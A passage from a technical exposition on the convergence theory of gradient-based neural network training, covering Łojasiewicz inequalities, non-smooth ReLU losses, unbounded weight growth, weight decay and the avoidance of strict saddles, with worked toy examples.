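The finite dataset also matters, because a loss averaged over infinitely many inputs may not be real-analytic. One example is a network with a single weight θ, output tanh(θx) and target 0, whose squared error is averaged over inputs x from a standard normal distribution. In the power series of this loss at θ = 0, the coefficient of θ^(2k) is the coefficient of z^(2k) in tanh²(z) multiplied by the average of x^(2k), which is 1·3·5⋯(2k−1). The coefficients of tanh² shrink only geometrically, so the series diverges for every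 θ ≠ 0 and the loss is not real-analytic at 0. The inequality still holds there with p = ½, because the curvature is 2, but it doesn't follow from the composition argument. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, the averaged loss is analytic.

Unlike analyticity, smoothness and convexity together don't guarantee the inequality. In *Characterizations of Łojasiewicz Inequalities* (2010), Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues constructed a twice continuously differentiable convex function on the plane that fails even Kurdyka's version of the inequality. Gradient flow still converges for this function, as it does for any convex function with a minimum, so the inequality is not necessary for convergence.

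Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, uses analyticity differently, to prove that a PL-type inequality holds at almost every setting of the weights. The constant in this inequality depends on the weights, as the factor 2(a² + b²) does in the two-weight network. Any point with a non-zero gradient satisfies such an inequality for some constant, so the difficulty is to control the constant during training. Wang proves that gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a critical point from almost every start, for a family of architectures that includes sufficiently wide transformers.

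### Networks with ReLU activations

With a ReLU between its two weights, the running example has the loss ½(b·max(0, a) − 1)². Where a is negative, the loss is constant at ½, so its gradient is zero. Where a is positive, the loss is the original polynomial ½(ab − 1)². At the point (0, 1), the slope in a is 0 on the left and −1 on the right, so the loss has no gradient there.

The usual replacement is the set of Clarke subgradients, which consists of all limits of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. At (0, 1) this set is the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). A critical point is now one whose set contains zero, and the inequality requires every subgradient near θ\* to have norm at least c·|L(θ) − L(θ\*)|^p. The inequality holds at (0, 1). Just to the right, the loss is below ½ by about a, while the gradient norm is about 1. On the kink and to its left, the loss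 equals ½, so the bound is zero and every subgradient satisfies it.

The same is true for ReLU networks in general because their losses have finitely many pieces. With H ReLU units and m training examples, there are at most 2^(Hm) patterns of units being on or off across the examples. Within one pattern, the network's outputs are polynomials in the weights, and polynomial inequalities define the region where the pattern applies. With squared error, the loss is therefore semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. Every such loss satisfies the inequality with some p below 1, whatever the data.

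Cross-entropy involves exponentials, so the loss of a ReLU network trained with it is not semialgebraic. Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues (2006) proved Kurdyka's version of the inequality for non-smooth functions definable in any o-minimal structure, in *Clarke subgradients of stratifiable functions*. One such structure contains the exponential function, so the theorem covers this loss.

The length argument also requires the loss to fall at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. This can fail for general functions with kinks, but Damek Davis and co-authors proved that it holds for definable functions at almost every time. A bounded path therefore has finite length and converges.

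When a loss has kinks, however, the starting point may not determine the path of the flow. From (0, 1), for example, the flow may stay where it is forever, because zero is a subgradient there, or it may move right and converge to about (0.79, 1.27).

Software may also return a value that is not a Clarke subgradient. For example, max(0, θ) − max(0, −θ) equals θ, whose slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0 returns 0 at θ = 0. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels introduced conservative fields to cover such cases. These generalised gradients may contain extra values at some points but still give the correct rate of change along any path at almost every time. Schechtman (2024), in *The gradient's limit of a definable family of functions*, proved that if a definable family of smooth functions approximates a function with kinks, the limits of their gradients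 form a conservative field.

If a loss has kinks, the inequality alone does not guarantee that descent with finite steps converges. Rodolfo Ríos-Zertuche constructed a function that satisfies the non-smooth inequality and on which the continuous flow converges, but descent with step sizes 1/(k+1) can oscillate forever.

### ReLU networks trained on a whole distribution

In *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows*, Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) study the loss averaged over a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite dataset. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, a single output and squared error. The averaging removes most of the kinks, because if a unit has a non-zero input weight, only a negligible set of inputs lies exactly at its threshold. Kinks can remain where all of a unit's input weights and its bias are zero. They define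 the gradient at these points as the limit of gradients for smoothed versions of ReLU, and they prove that each starting point has exactly one path on which any unit whose input weights and bias reach zero keeps them there.

If the target function and the density of the inputs are both piecewise polynomial, with finitely many pieces that have flat boundaries, then every path whose weights do not go off to infinity converges to a critical point. At time t, the distance to the limit is at most C(1 + t)^(−β) for some positive C and β, and the loss is within C/(1 + t) of its limit. The condition on the weights is slightly weaker than boundedness, since it excludes only paths whose norm tends to infinity.

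The piecewise polynomial assumption is there because the integral of a semialgebraic function may not be semialgebraic. For example, 1/x is semialgebraic, but its integral from 1 to θ is ln θ, which is not. Eberle and co-authors therefore work with a smaller class of functions, polynomial in the inputs on each piece, and show that integrating a function in this class over an input gives another function in the class. Jentzen and Riekert had earlier assumed only a continuous target and an integrable density, but they had shown only that the loss along a bounded path converges to the loss of some critical point.

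*On the Existence of Global Minima and Convergence Analyses* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2022) extends the inequality to any number of hidden layers under the same assumptions. These assumptions are less restrictive than they seem, because training in practice minimises the loss on a finite dataset, and that loss is semialgebraic without them.

### Chatterjee's criterion

None of these results determines where a path ends. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a condition on the starting point that guarantees a loss of zero. The loss must be non-negative and twice continuously differentiable, but it need not be analytic. For a ball of radius r around the start θ₀, let α(θ₀, r) be the infimum, over points in the ball with non-zero loss, of

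‖∇L(θ)‖² / L(θ).

This is a local PL constant, measured against zero instead of the unknown global minimum. The criterion is

4·L(θ₀) < r² · α(θ₀, r).

If some r satisfies the condition, the flow stays in the ball and converges to a point θ\* with zero loss. At time t the loss is at most e^(−αt)·L(θ₀), and the distance to θ\* is at most r·e^(−αt/2). Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step also converges to a zero-loss point in the ball.

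The criterion follows from the bound on path length. Inside the ball the inequality holds with p = ½, c = √α and limiting loss 0, so the path is at most 2√(L(θ₀)/α) long. The criterion requires this bound to be less than r, so the path stays inside the ball. The theorem proves, rather than assumes, that a global minimum exists and that the weights stay bounded. But if the ball contains a critical point with positive loss, α is zero and the criterion fails.

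In the two-weight network the ratio is 2(a² + b²). For a start at distance R from the origin and r < R, α is 2(R − r)², and the best choice is r = R/2. The criterion then simplifies to

|ab − 1| < (a² + b²)/4.

The start (1, 0.8) meets the criterion, since 0.2 is less than 0.41. The start (1, −0.5) does not, since 1.5 is more than 0.31, but its path still converges to a global minimum. About 18% of starts drawn from a standard normal distribution meet the criterion, while almost every start leads to a global minimum.

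Starting points with a = 0 satisfy the inequality whenever |b| > 2. Chatterjee's theorem for deep networks uses the same kind of starting point: the first layer's weights and all biases are zero, the weights of later hidden layers are positive, and the output weights are large. With these zeros the network outputs zero, so the starting loss is the mean squared target however large the output weights are. Larger output weights increase both the gradient with respect to the first layer and α. The positive weights keep contributions from different paths through the network from cancelling.

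The theorem covers networks of any depth and width whose activations are smooth, strictly increasing, and zero at zero. Its main restriction is that the training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. The handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, for example, has far too many examples, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

Chatterjee also shows that training from the usual Gaussian initialisation reaches zero loss with positive probability, but the proof's lower bound on that probability is exponentially small in the number of weights after the first layer. In experiments on small synthetic problems with two hidden layers of five units, training from the recommended initialisation reduced the loss exponentially by several orders of magnitude, while training from Gaussian initialisations did not consistently reach zero.

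### Infinite width and continuous depth

The guarantee for analytic losses depends on the number of weights being finite. Consider a loss with infinitely many weights,

L(x) = ½ · Σₖ xₖ²/k.

The inequality can fail when there are infinitely many weights. The quadratic loss L(w) = Σ w_k²/(2k), summed over all k ≥ 1, has only one critical point, the origin. If the k-th weight is s > 0 and the others are zero, the loss is s²/(2k) and the gradient norm is s/k. For a fixed s and any p < 1, the ratio of the gradient norm to L^p is proportional to k^(p−1), which tends to zero as k grows. Because s can be arbitrarily small, no constant c > 0 satisfies ‖∇L‖ ≥ cL^p near the origin. In infinitely many dimensions, a bounded path also need not have a limit point.

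Such losses arise when the number of hidden units tends to infinity. If the output is the average of the units' contributions, a distribution over a single unit's weights describes the whole network, and training moves this distribution. The natural distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance mass must move to turn one into the other.

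Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, prove that if this flow converges in W₂ and the initial distribution gives positive probability to every region of weights, the limit is a global minimum. Under further conditions that depend on the activation, the result covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU networks with one hidden layer, and a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. The proof shows that around any limit that is not a global minimum, there is a region of weights from which some units' weights grow without bound. Since the initial distribution puts some units in that region, the distribution could not have converged in W₂.

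The theorem does not prove that the flow converges. For finite analytic networks, a bounded path does converge, but possibly to a poor critical point.

Isobe (2023) proves convergence itself for one continuous-depth model in *A Convergence Result of a Continuous Model of Deep Learning*. The model is the limit of a residual network as the number of layers and the width of each layer tend to infinity, so every depth between 0 and 1 has its own distribution of weights. The training objective includes a fixed penalty of ε/2 times the average squared weight, as in weight decay.

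The proof uses a Łojasiewicz–Simon inequality, an infinite-dimensional version that Leon Simon introduced in 1983. Simon's method requires the Hessian at the critical point to be well behaved in all but finitely many directions, which reduces the problem to a finite-dimensional one where Łojasiewicz's theorem applies. The quadratic loss above fails this requirement because its curvatures 1/k tend to zero. Adding (ε/2)·Σₖ xₖ² raises every curvature to at least ε and restores the inequality with p = ½.

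Isobe assumes that the layers and the loss function are analytic and do not grow too fast, and that the initial weights are bounded and vary regularly with depth. The penalty must also outweigh a bound on the layers' curvature in their weights, which it always does if each layer is linear in its weights, up to a constant term. Under these assumptions, Isobe proves that training converges to a single critical point, which may not be a global minimum. Isobe also gives an example in which the condition on the penalty fails and training does not converge.

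## Weights that stay bounded and weights that grow without limit

The length argument uses the Łojasiewicz inequality near a limit point of the path. A path that runs to infinity has no limit point, so the argument does not apply to it. Boundedness therefore needs a separate proof, and for many networks it does not hold.

### Convergence or escape

The inequality rules out paths that repeatedly travel far out and come back. If the weights return to some bounded region at arbitrarily late times, they have a limit point there, and the length bound at that point forces them to converge to it. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) proves the resulting dichotomy for fully connected networks. If the activation and the loss function are smooth enough and definable in an o-minimal structure, either gradient flow converges to a critical point or the norm of the weights tends to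 infinity. This covers tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU, with squared error or cross-entropy.

Escape is slow. The distance travelled is the integral of the gradient norm, so for a non-negative loss the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖θ(t) − θ(0)‖ ≤ √(t · ∫‖∇L‖² ds) ≤ √(t · L(θ(0))).

If the weights grow without limit, the loss still converges, because it keeps falling and cannot go below zero, but its limit can be high. Consider a sigmoid unit with a single weight w and output 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), trained on input 1 with target 1 and input 10 with target 0. The summed squared error has its only minimum, about 0.32, near w = −0.2, and a local maximum near w = 0.47. From any start to the right of this maximum, w increases forever and the loss falls towards 1, more than three times the minimum. A start drawn from a standard normal distribution has a 32% chance of landing there. So when the weights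 can grow without limit, gradient descent can fail to reach a local minimum from a large share of starts.

Kranz and colleagues call a limit such as 1 an asymptotic critical value, which is a level the loss approaches as the norm of the weights grows without limit and the product of that norm and the gradient norm tends to zero. A definable loss has only finitely many critical and asymptotic critical values. If the loss along a path gets close enough to the infimum, the greatest lower bound of the loss function, it must therefore converge to the infimum, whether or not the weights converge.

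### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, with λ > 0. Gradient flow never raises the sum, so if L is non-negative,

(λ/2)‖θ(t)‖² ≤ L(θ(t)) + (λ/2)‖θ(t)‖² ≤ L(θ(0)) + (λ/2)‖θ(0)‖².

The right-hand side is fixed at the start, so the weights stay bounded. The same two lines show that every sublevel set of the penalised loss (the weights with loss at most a given value) is bounded. Such a function is coercive, and a continuous coercive function has a global minimum. The proof uses no properties of the network. Because the penalty is a polynomial, adding it to a real-analytic loss keeps the loss real-analytic.

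The penalised loss has different minima. In the two-weight network with λ < 1, the penalty replaces the curve of minima ab = 1 with two isolated minima at a = b = ±√(1 − λ), and a² − b², which is constant without the penalty, decays as e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, the flow from (1, −0.5) ends at about (0.995, 0.995) instead of (1.20, 0.83). In the three-weight network, the penalty turns the non-strict saddle at the origin into a local minimum with loss ½, so it is not clear that the penalty helps there.

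### Linear networks

Without weight decay, a falling loss does not by itself bound the weights of even the two-weight network, since every point (k, 1/k) has loss zero. The missing ingredient is the conserved quantity. Gradient flow on ½(ab − 1)² is

da/dt = −b(ab − 1) and db/dt = −a(ab − 1).

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b gives −2ab(ab − 1) both times. So a² and b² change at the same rate, and c = a² − b² stays constant.

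The falling loss bounds the product of the weights, because |ab − 1| is at most √(2L₀), where L₀ is the starting loss. The identity

(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)²

then bounds the weights themselves. From (1, −0.5), the product never exceeds 2.5 in size and c = 0.75, so a² + b² is at most 5.06. The path is bounded and therefore converges to a critical point. Since a² = b² + 0.75 is never below 0.75, a cannot reach zero, which excludes the origin and keeps a positive. The path therefore ends at (1.20, 0.83), the only minimum with a > 0 and a² − b² = 0.75.

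The conservation law comes from a symmetry. Multiplying a by any κ > 0 and dividing b by κ leaves ab unchanged, so the loss is constant along this rescaling and the gradient is perpendicular to it. This holds for any loss that depends on the weights only through ab.

Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, extend the argument to networks with any number of layers, whose output is W_(H+1)···W₁x for weight matrices W₁ to W_(H+1). Gradient flow keeps each matrix

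W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) − W_jW_jᵀ

constant. Its trace is the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers, so it is enough to bound one layer.

The norms alone would not suffice, because two large matrices can have a product of zero. The diagonal matrices diag(k, 0) and diag(0, k) are an example. But W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ would then differ by entries of size k², and the law fixes their difference at its initial value. Large adjacent layers therefore have to line up, and their product has to be large too. With g for the squared norm of the last layer, this leads to

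dg/dt ≤ −2C₀g^(H+1) + C₁(1 + g^H)

with positive constants C₀ and C₁. For large g the negative term dominates, so g cannot grow past a certain level. The loss is a polynomial, and every path converges to a critical point at a rate of at least t^(−α), where α > 0 depends only on the network's dimensions.

Chitour and colleagues change coordinates to absorb the data into the first layer, then run gradient flow in the new coordinates. This matches ordinary training only if the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance. Bah and colleagues used the same conservation law to prove convergence for the original weights.

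Bounding the weights of convolutional layers takes another idea. Each layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input. *Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2026) studies linear networks of these layers. It bounds the filters by treating each one as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the only conserved quantities it uses are the differences between the filters' squared norms. When filters move one position at a time, composing two layers multiplies their polynomials. For example, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) compose to (1, 0, −1) because (1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x².

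The product of two non-zero polynomials is never zero, whereas the product of two non-zero matrices can be. Diederen and colleagues prove a quantitative version of this property of polynomials, in which every factor is bounded if the product has bounded coefficients and the differences between the factors' squared norms are fixed. If the training inputs span the whole input space, the product stays bounded as the loss falls, so training converges to a critical point. The theorem covers squared error and several smooth losses that grow linearly for large errors. It doesn't cover cross-entropy, because the network's outputs can grow without limit while the cross-entropy loss stays small.

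### Cross-entropy on data that the network can separate

The simplest classifier has one weight w and one example, with input 1 and label +1. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), whose slope −1/(1 + e^w) is never zero. Gradient flow solves dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w), and from w = 0 the solution satisfies

w + e^w = t + 1.

For large t, w is therefore close to ln t and the loss is close to 1/t.

| Time t | Weight w | Loss |
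|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.000001 |

The ratio of the slope's size to the loss tends to 1 as w grows. An inequality with p = 1 therefore holds along the path but fails for every smaller p, as on the spiral of the Mexican hat, so nothing bounds the path's length.

The same thing happens in any network with a linear output layer that can classify all its training examples correctly. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by k multiplies every output by k, so the loss tends to zero as k grows. But every example has positive loss at any finite output, so no finite weights reach zero loss. The loss can have a minimum when labels conflict. If the one-weight classifier's training data contains the same input once with each label, its loss is log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w), which has a minimum at w = 0.

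Weight decay also restores a minimum. In the first example, the weight stops at 3.36 with λ = 0.01 and at 7.23 with λ = 0.0001.

### Convergence in direction

With the loss log(1 + e^(−ab)), a² − b² is still constant for the two-weight network, because the loss depends only on ab. From (1, −0.5), both weights grow without limit, reaching about (2.32, 2.15) at t = 23 and (3.22, 3.10) at t = 1,250. As they grow, their squares still differ by 0.75, so the ratio b/a tends to 1. The weights don't converge, but their direction θ/‖θ‖ tends to (1, 1)/√2.

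Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyse this behaviour for deep networks under three main assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous: multiplying all weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^K for some fixed K. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with K equal to the number of layers.
- The loss function has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
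- At some time the summed loss falls below a threshold, ln 2 for cross-entropy with two classes, which forces every training example to be classified correctly.

The weight norm then grows like (log t)^(1/K), or √(log t) for the two-weight network. An example's margin is its output multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and the normalised margin is the smallest margin in the training set after rescaling the weights to length 1. Lyu and Li also show that every limit point of the weights' direction satisfies the first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) for maximising the normalised margin. In the two-weight network the normalised margin is ab/(a² + b²), which is largest at a = b. In deeper networks a KKT point need not be a maximum.

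For gradient descent with finite steps, their theorem also requires small steps and a twice differentiable network, which excludes ReLU networks. Their experiments on MNIST show how slow the process is. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin of a convolutional network had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When the learning rate rose as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10^(−800).

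Lyu and Li did not prove that the direction of the weights converges, and they built a smooth homogeneous function from the Mexican hat on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out by also assuming that the network is definable. They proved that the direction then traces a curve of finite length and therefore converges, as does the normalised margin of every training example. Homogeneity excludes biases and skip connections, but the margins also settled in their experiment with DenseNet, an image classifier that has both.

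*On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, November 2026) removes the assumptions of homogeneity and a loss threshold. Its theorem applies to any fully connected network with biases whose activation and loss function are definable and continuously differentiable. The direction of the weights converges from every starting point, whether or not the weights stay bounded. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero, so the homogeneous theorem is still the relevant one for ReLU networks.

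The proof resembles the length argument. Do and colleagues construct a bounded quantity that falls at least as fast as the direction moves, apart from an error that depends on the weight norm, and show that the total error is finite. The direction therefore travels a finite distance. They also show that this distance can be infinite when the loss is analytic but not definable. An analytic function such as sin x can oscillate infinitely often on the way to infinity.

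### Targets with no best fit

Squared error can also drive the weights to infinity. Suppose a network with one input and two softplus units has to learn x² on the interval from −1 to 1. Write σ for softplus and choose a small h > 0. The output

(4/h²) · [σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2 ln 2]

equals x² − h²x⁴/24 up to smaller terms. With h = 0.1 the error is at most about 0.0004 and the two output weights are 400. With h = 0.01 the error is a hundred times smaller and the output weights are 40,000.

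No softplus network with finite weights equals x² exactly on an interval. Such a network is analytic in its input, so if it equalled x² on an interval it would equal x² everywhere, but its output grows at most linearly. Kranz and colleagues prove the same for every polynomial target of degree at least two and for a class of activations that includes tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU. They also show that an exact fit is already impossible on some finite number N of training inputs in general position, because definable functions have limited oscillation. Yet a network of fixed size can get arbitrarily close to the target if one hidden layer is wide enough. For one input and a quadratic target, the width they require is two, as in the softplus example.

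Weights must grow in this situation, whatever the training method. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) shows that networks of a fixed size with weights below a fixed bound form a compact set of functions. If the weights stayed bounded while the network approached some target, a subsequence of them would converge, and the limiting weights would fit the target exactly. The paper also shows that for every practically relevant activation, there are functions that a fixed-size network can approach in mean error but never represent.

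Gradient flow may approach the infimum of the loss or stop at a critical point on the way. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, settle which happens when the starting loss is low. They fit a step function on an interval using a network with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units. Two units can form a ramp of slope k across the step, with an integrated squared error of 1/(12k), so the infimum is zero. No ReLU network attains it, because its output is continuous. They prove that the loss at every critical point is at least some ε > 0, which depends on the width. A path that starts below ε can therefore never reach a critical point, and its weights go to infinity.

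Kranz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for polynomial targets and deep networks, because a loss with finitely many critical values also has an interval just above its infimum that contains none. Neither theorem gives the size of ε or covers starts above it. Kranz and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials, using 20 random initialisations for each of five activations. The weight norm grew as the error fell, without any special choice of starting point. They saw the same growth when training on MNIST and on solutions of two differential equations. Because the runs were finite, this growth is consistent with either divergence or slow convergence to distant weights.

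Convergence in direction is of limited use here. In the softplus example, the output weights and output bias become so much larger than the input weights as h shrinks that the limiting direction has input weights of zero. A network with the weights of that limiting direction outputs 0 for every input, even though the networks themselves approach x² as h shrinks.

### Squared error without weight decay

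Squared error keeps the weights of linear networks bounded, but there is no general theorem for non-linear networks, and the linear proof does not carry over to them. Chitour and colleagues point out that ReLU networks conserve the differences between layer norms, but that control of the matrices' off-diagonal entries, which the linear proof needs, may be lost. The convergence theorem of Eberle and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it excludes paths that run to infinity without identifying them.

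Kranz and colleagues note that a ReLU network has a global minimum when the target is a polynomial, so the softplus mechanism cannot operate there. But having a minimum doesn't guarantee that the weights stay bounded. The sigmoid unit with two examples also has a minimum, and its weights still grow without limit from 32% of its starting points.

Do and colleagues believe that in most training of deep networks the weights neither converge nor stay bounded, and they cite numerical simulations and proofs in special settings as strong evidence. If they are right, the Łojasiewicz half of the argument applies to ordinary training mainly when weight decay is used.

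## Why almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle

When the weights stay bounded and the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, gradient flow converges to a critical point. That point can be a saddle, as it is when the two-weight network starts at (1, −1). The stable set of a saddle is the set of starting points from which the weights converge to it. For a strict saddle this set has measure zero, and so does the union of the stable sets of all strict saddles. The proof requires only that the loss has continuous second derivatives and that the flow exists at all later times.

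### The saddle of the two-weight network

The saddle at the origin is easiest to study in the coordinates u = a + b and v = a − b. Adding and subtracting the two gradient flow equations gives

du/dt = (1 − ab)·u and dv/dt = −(1 − ab)·v.

Near the origin ab is close to zero, so u grows roughly as e^t while v shrinks roughly as e^(−t).

On the line u = 0 we have b = −a, so 1 − ab = 1 + a², which is at least 1. By the first equation u stays at zero, and by the second v shrinks to zero, so every path that starts on this line converges to the saddle. For example, the path from (1, −1) is a = −b = 1/√(2e^(2t) − 1).

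No other starting point leads to the saddle. If u is not zero at the start, it never becomes zero. If the path converged to the origin, 1 − ab would approach 1, so |u| would eventually keep growing, which contradicts u converging to zero. The stable set of the saddle is therefore exactly the line a + b = 0.

### The centre-stable manifold theorem

Close to a critical point θ\*, the loss is approximately L(θ\*) + ½Σλᵢxᵢ², where the λᵢ are the curvatures and xᵢ is the displacement along the i-th eigenvector. If this approximation were exact, each displacement would evolve separately, as xᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt)·xᵢ(0). The weights would stay near θ\* only if they started with no displacement in the directions of negative curvature. These starting points form a subspace E, spanned by the eigenvectors with positive or zero curvature.

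The centre-stable manifold theorem replaces this flat subspace with a curved surface and drops the assumption that the loss is quadratic. Write φₜ(θ) for the point that gradient flow reaches at time t from θ, n for the number of weights, and q for the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at θ\*. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, there are an open ball U around θ\* and a surface W of dimension n − q, tangent to E at θ\*, such that

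φₜ(θ) ∈ U for all t ≥ 0 implies θ ∈ W.

So every trajectory that never leaves the ball starts on the surface W. At a strict saddle, q is at least 1, so W has at most n − 1 dimensions and therefore zero volume. Work on optimisation usually takes the theorem from Michael Shub's 1987 textbook, which states it for maps applied repeatedly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for gradient flow.

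The "centre" directions are those of zero curvature. The Hessian does not determine how the flow behaves along them, but the theorem always includes them in W. For example, take the loss −½x² + g(z), where g has zero slope and curvature at 0. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues −1 and 0. The flow along z depends on g, but x grows as e^t, so W is the line x = 0 for every such g.

| g(z) | Flow along the line x = 0 |
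|---|---|
| 0 | no movement; every point of the line is a saddle |
| z⁴/4 | every start converges to the origin |
| z³/3 | positive starts converge to the origin, negative ones move away |
| −z⁴/4 | every start except the origin moves away |

W can thus be much larger than the stable set, but the proof needs only a surface without volume that contains every trapped start. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, however, W has all n dimensions and the theorem gives no information. The one-weight loss x³ has such a critical point at 0, and gradient flow from any x₀ > 0 converges to it along x(t) = x₀/(1 + 3x₀t). Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, use the same function to show that saddle avoidance for gradient descent does not extend to non-strict saddles.

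If no curvature is zero, the stable set near the saddle is a smooth surface of dimension n − q. *Distributed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2020) describes this surface as invariant and repulsive, meaning that paths that start on it stay on it and paths that start beside it move away.

### Why the trapped starts have no volume

The full theorem takes several pages to prove, but a short calculation shows that the set of starting points trapped near a strict saddle has measure zero. The calculation compares two trajectories that both stay in a small ball around the saddle forever.

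Let −β be the negative eigenvalue closest to zero, and let U be small enough that the Hessian differs from its value at the saddle by at most β/8 throughout U. Each displacement from the saddle has a part y along the directions of negative curvature and a part x along all the others. Let Δx and Δy be the differences between the two trajectories in these parts, and Δ the whole difference.

On an exactly quadratic loss, |Δy| would grow at a rate of at least β and |Δx| would not grow. The variation of the Hessian within U changes the velocity of Δ by at most (β/8)·|Δ|. The quantity D = |Δy|² − |Δx|² therefore satisfies

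dD/dt ≥ 2β|Δy|² − (β/4)·|Δ|·(|Δx| + |Δy|).

Suppose |Δy| > |Δx| at some moment. Then |Δ| is at most √2·|Δy| and the sum in parentheses is at most 2|Δy|, so the right-hand side is at least 1.29β|Δy|², which is more than βD. From then on D grows at least as fast as e^(βt). But two points in U are never further apart than the diameter of U, so D cannot grow forever.

So |Δy| ≤ |Δx| for any two trapped trajectories, including at the start. Two trapped starts with the same x must have the same y, so the trapped starts lie on the graph of a function of x whose slope never exceeds 1. Such a graph has no volume. In the two-weight network, β is 1 and the calculation holds in a disc of radius 0.28 around the origin.

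Achour and colleagues prove their version of the theorem by applying the same comparison to the flow at whole-number times. They note that the surface is smooth if the loss is, although the measure-zero result does not depend on this.

### From one ball to the whole weight space

The rest of the proof closes two gaps that Lee and colleagues point out in any argument limited to the neighbourhood of a saddle. Training can start anywhere in the weight space, usually far from the saddle, and a path that escapes one saddle might still converge to another.

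Every strict saddle s has a ball Uₛ of the kind just described. If there were only countably many saddles, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, we could treat them one by one, because a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. An uncountable union of such sets can have positive measure, as the plane does even though it is a union of single points, each with measure zero. Saddles of network losses can form curves and surfaces, which contain uncountably many points. Lee and co-authors therefore assumed isolated saddles in their 2016 theorem. Panageas and Piliouras, in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), removed this assumption using Lindelöf's lemma, which guarantees that countably many of the balls contain all the saddles.

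To prove the lemma, we choose for each saddle s a smaller ball inside Uₛ that contains s and has a rational radius and rational centre coordinates. Only countably many such balls exist. For each one chosen, we keep a single Uₛ that contains it. This leaves countably many balls U₁, U₂, U₃, ..., which together still contain every strict saddle. The set Wⱼ of starts whose trajectories never leave Uⱼ has measure zero.

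Now take any start θ from which the flow converges to a strict saddle. The saddle lies in some Uⱼ. Because the ball is open, there is a whole number N such that the path stays inside Uⱼ from time N onwards. The point φ_N(θ) is then a start whose trajectory never leaves Uⱼ, so it belongs to Wⱼ. In other words, θ belongs to φ_N⁻¹(Wⱼ), the set of all points that the flow carries into Wⱼ in time N. Every start that leads to a strict saddle therefore lies in the union

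⋃ⱼ ⋃_N φ_N⁻¹(Wⱼ), with j = 1, 2, 3, ... and N = 0, 1, 2, ....

Using whole-number times keeps this union countable. It remains to show that each set in it has measure zero.

Any one point on a gradient-flow path determines the whole path, so the flow can be run backwards, and two different starts never reach the same point at the same time. The backward map has continuous first derivatives, so in a bounded region it stretches distances by at most some factor K and volumes by at most Kⁿ. For any ε > 0, small balls of total volume ε can cover a bounded piece of Wⱼ, and the backward map turns them into sets of total volume at most Kⁿε. The piece therefore comes from a set of measure zero. Countably many such pieces make up Wⱼ, so all of Wⱼ also comes from a set of measure zero, which completes the proof.

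The flow multiplies the volume of a small region by the exponential of minus the sum of the curvatures, integrated over time. In the two-weight network this sum is a² + b². The factor can become tiny, but it is never zero at a finite time.

Running the flow backwards can send the weights to infinity in finite time. On the loss θ⁴/4, for example, gradient flow moves θ to θ/√(1 + 2θ²) in one unit of time, so no start reaches a point beyond 0.71. The proof still holds, because a point that no start reaches adds nothing to the set of starts that lead to a saddle. Running the flow forwards cannot send the weights to infinity in finite time if the loss is non-negative, because this limits how far they can travel in a given time.

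Bah and colleagues prove the same theorem by a different route. They observe the flow at times 1/n, 2/n, 3/n, … and apply the result of Lee and co-authors for repeated maps. They write the derivative of the map at a saddle with Hessian H as I − H/n plus an error that is small compared with 1/n. With this error, they can guarantee an eigenvalue above 1 only when n is large enough, and how large depends on the saddle, so they take one more countable union, over n. The exact derivative is the matrix exponential e^(−H/n), whose largest eigenvalue is above 1 for every n, so a single choice of n is enough. Their theorem also covers weights constrained to a curved surface such as a sphere.

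### A network with a line of saddles

A network with three weights shows why the covering step matters. Let one hidden unit multiply the input by a and send the result to two outputs, with weights b₁ and b₂. On input 1 with targets 1 and 0, the loss is

L = ½(ab₁ − 1)² + ½(ab₂)².

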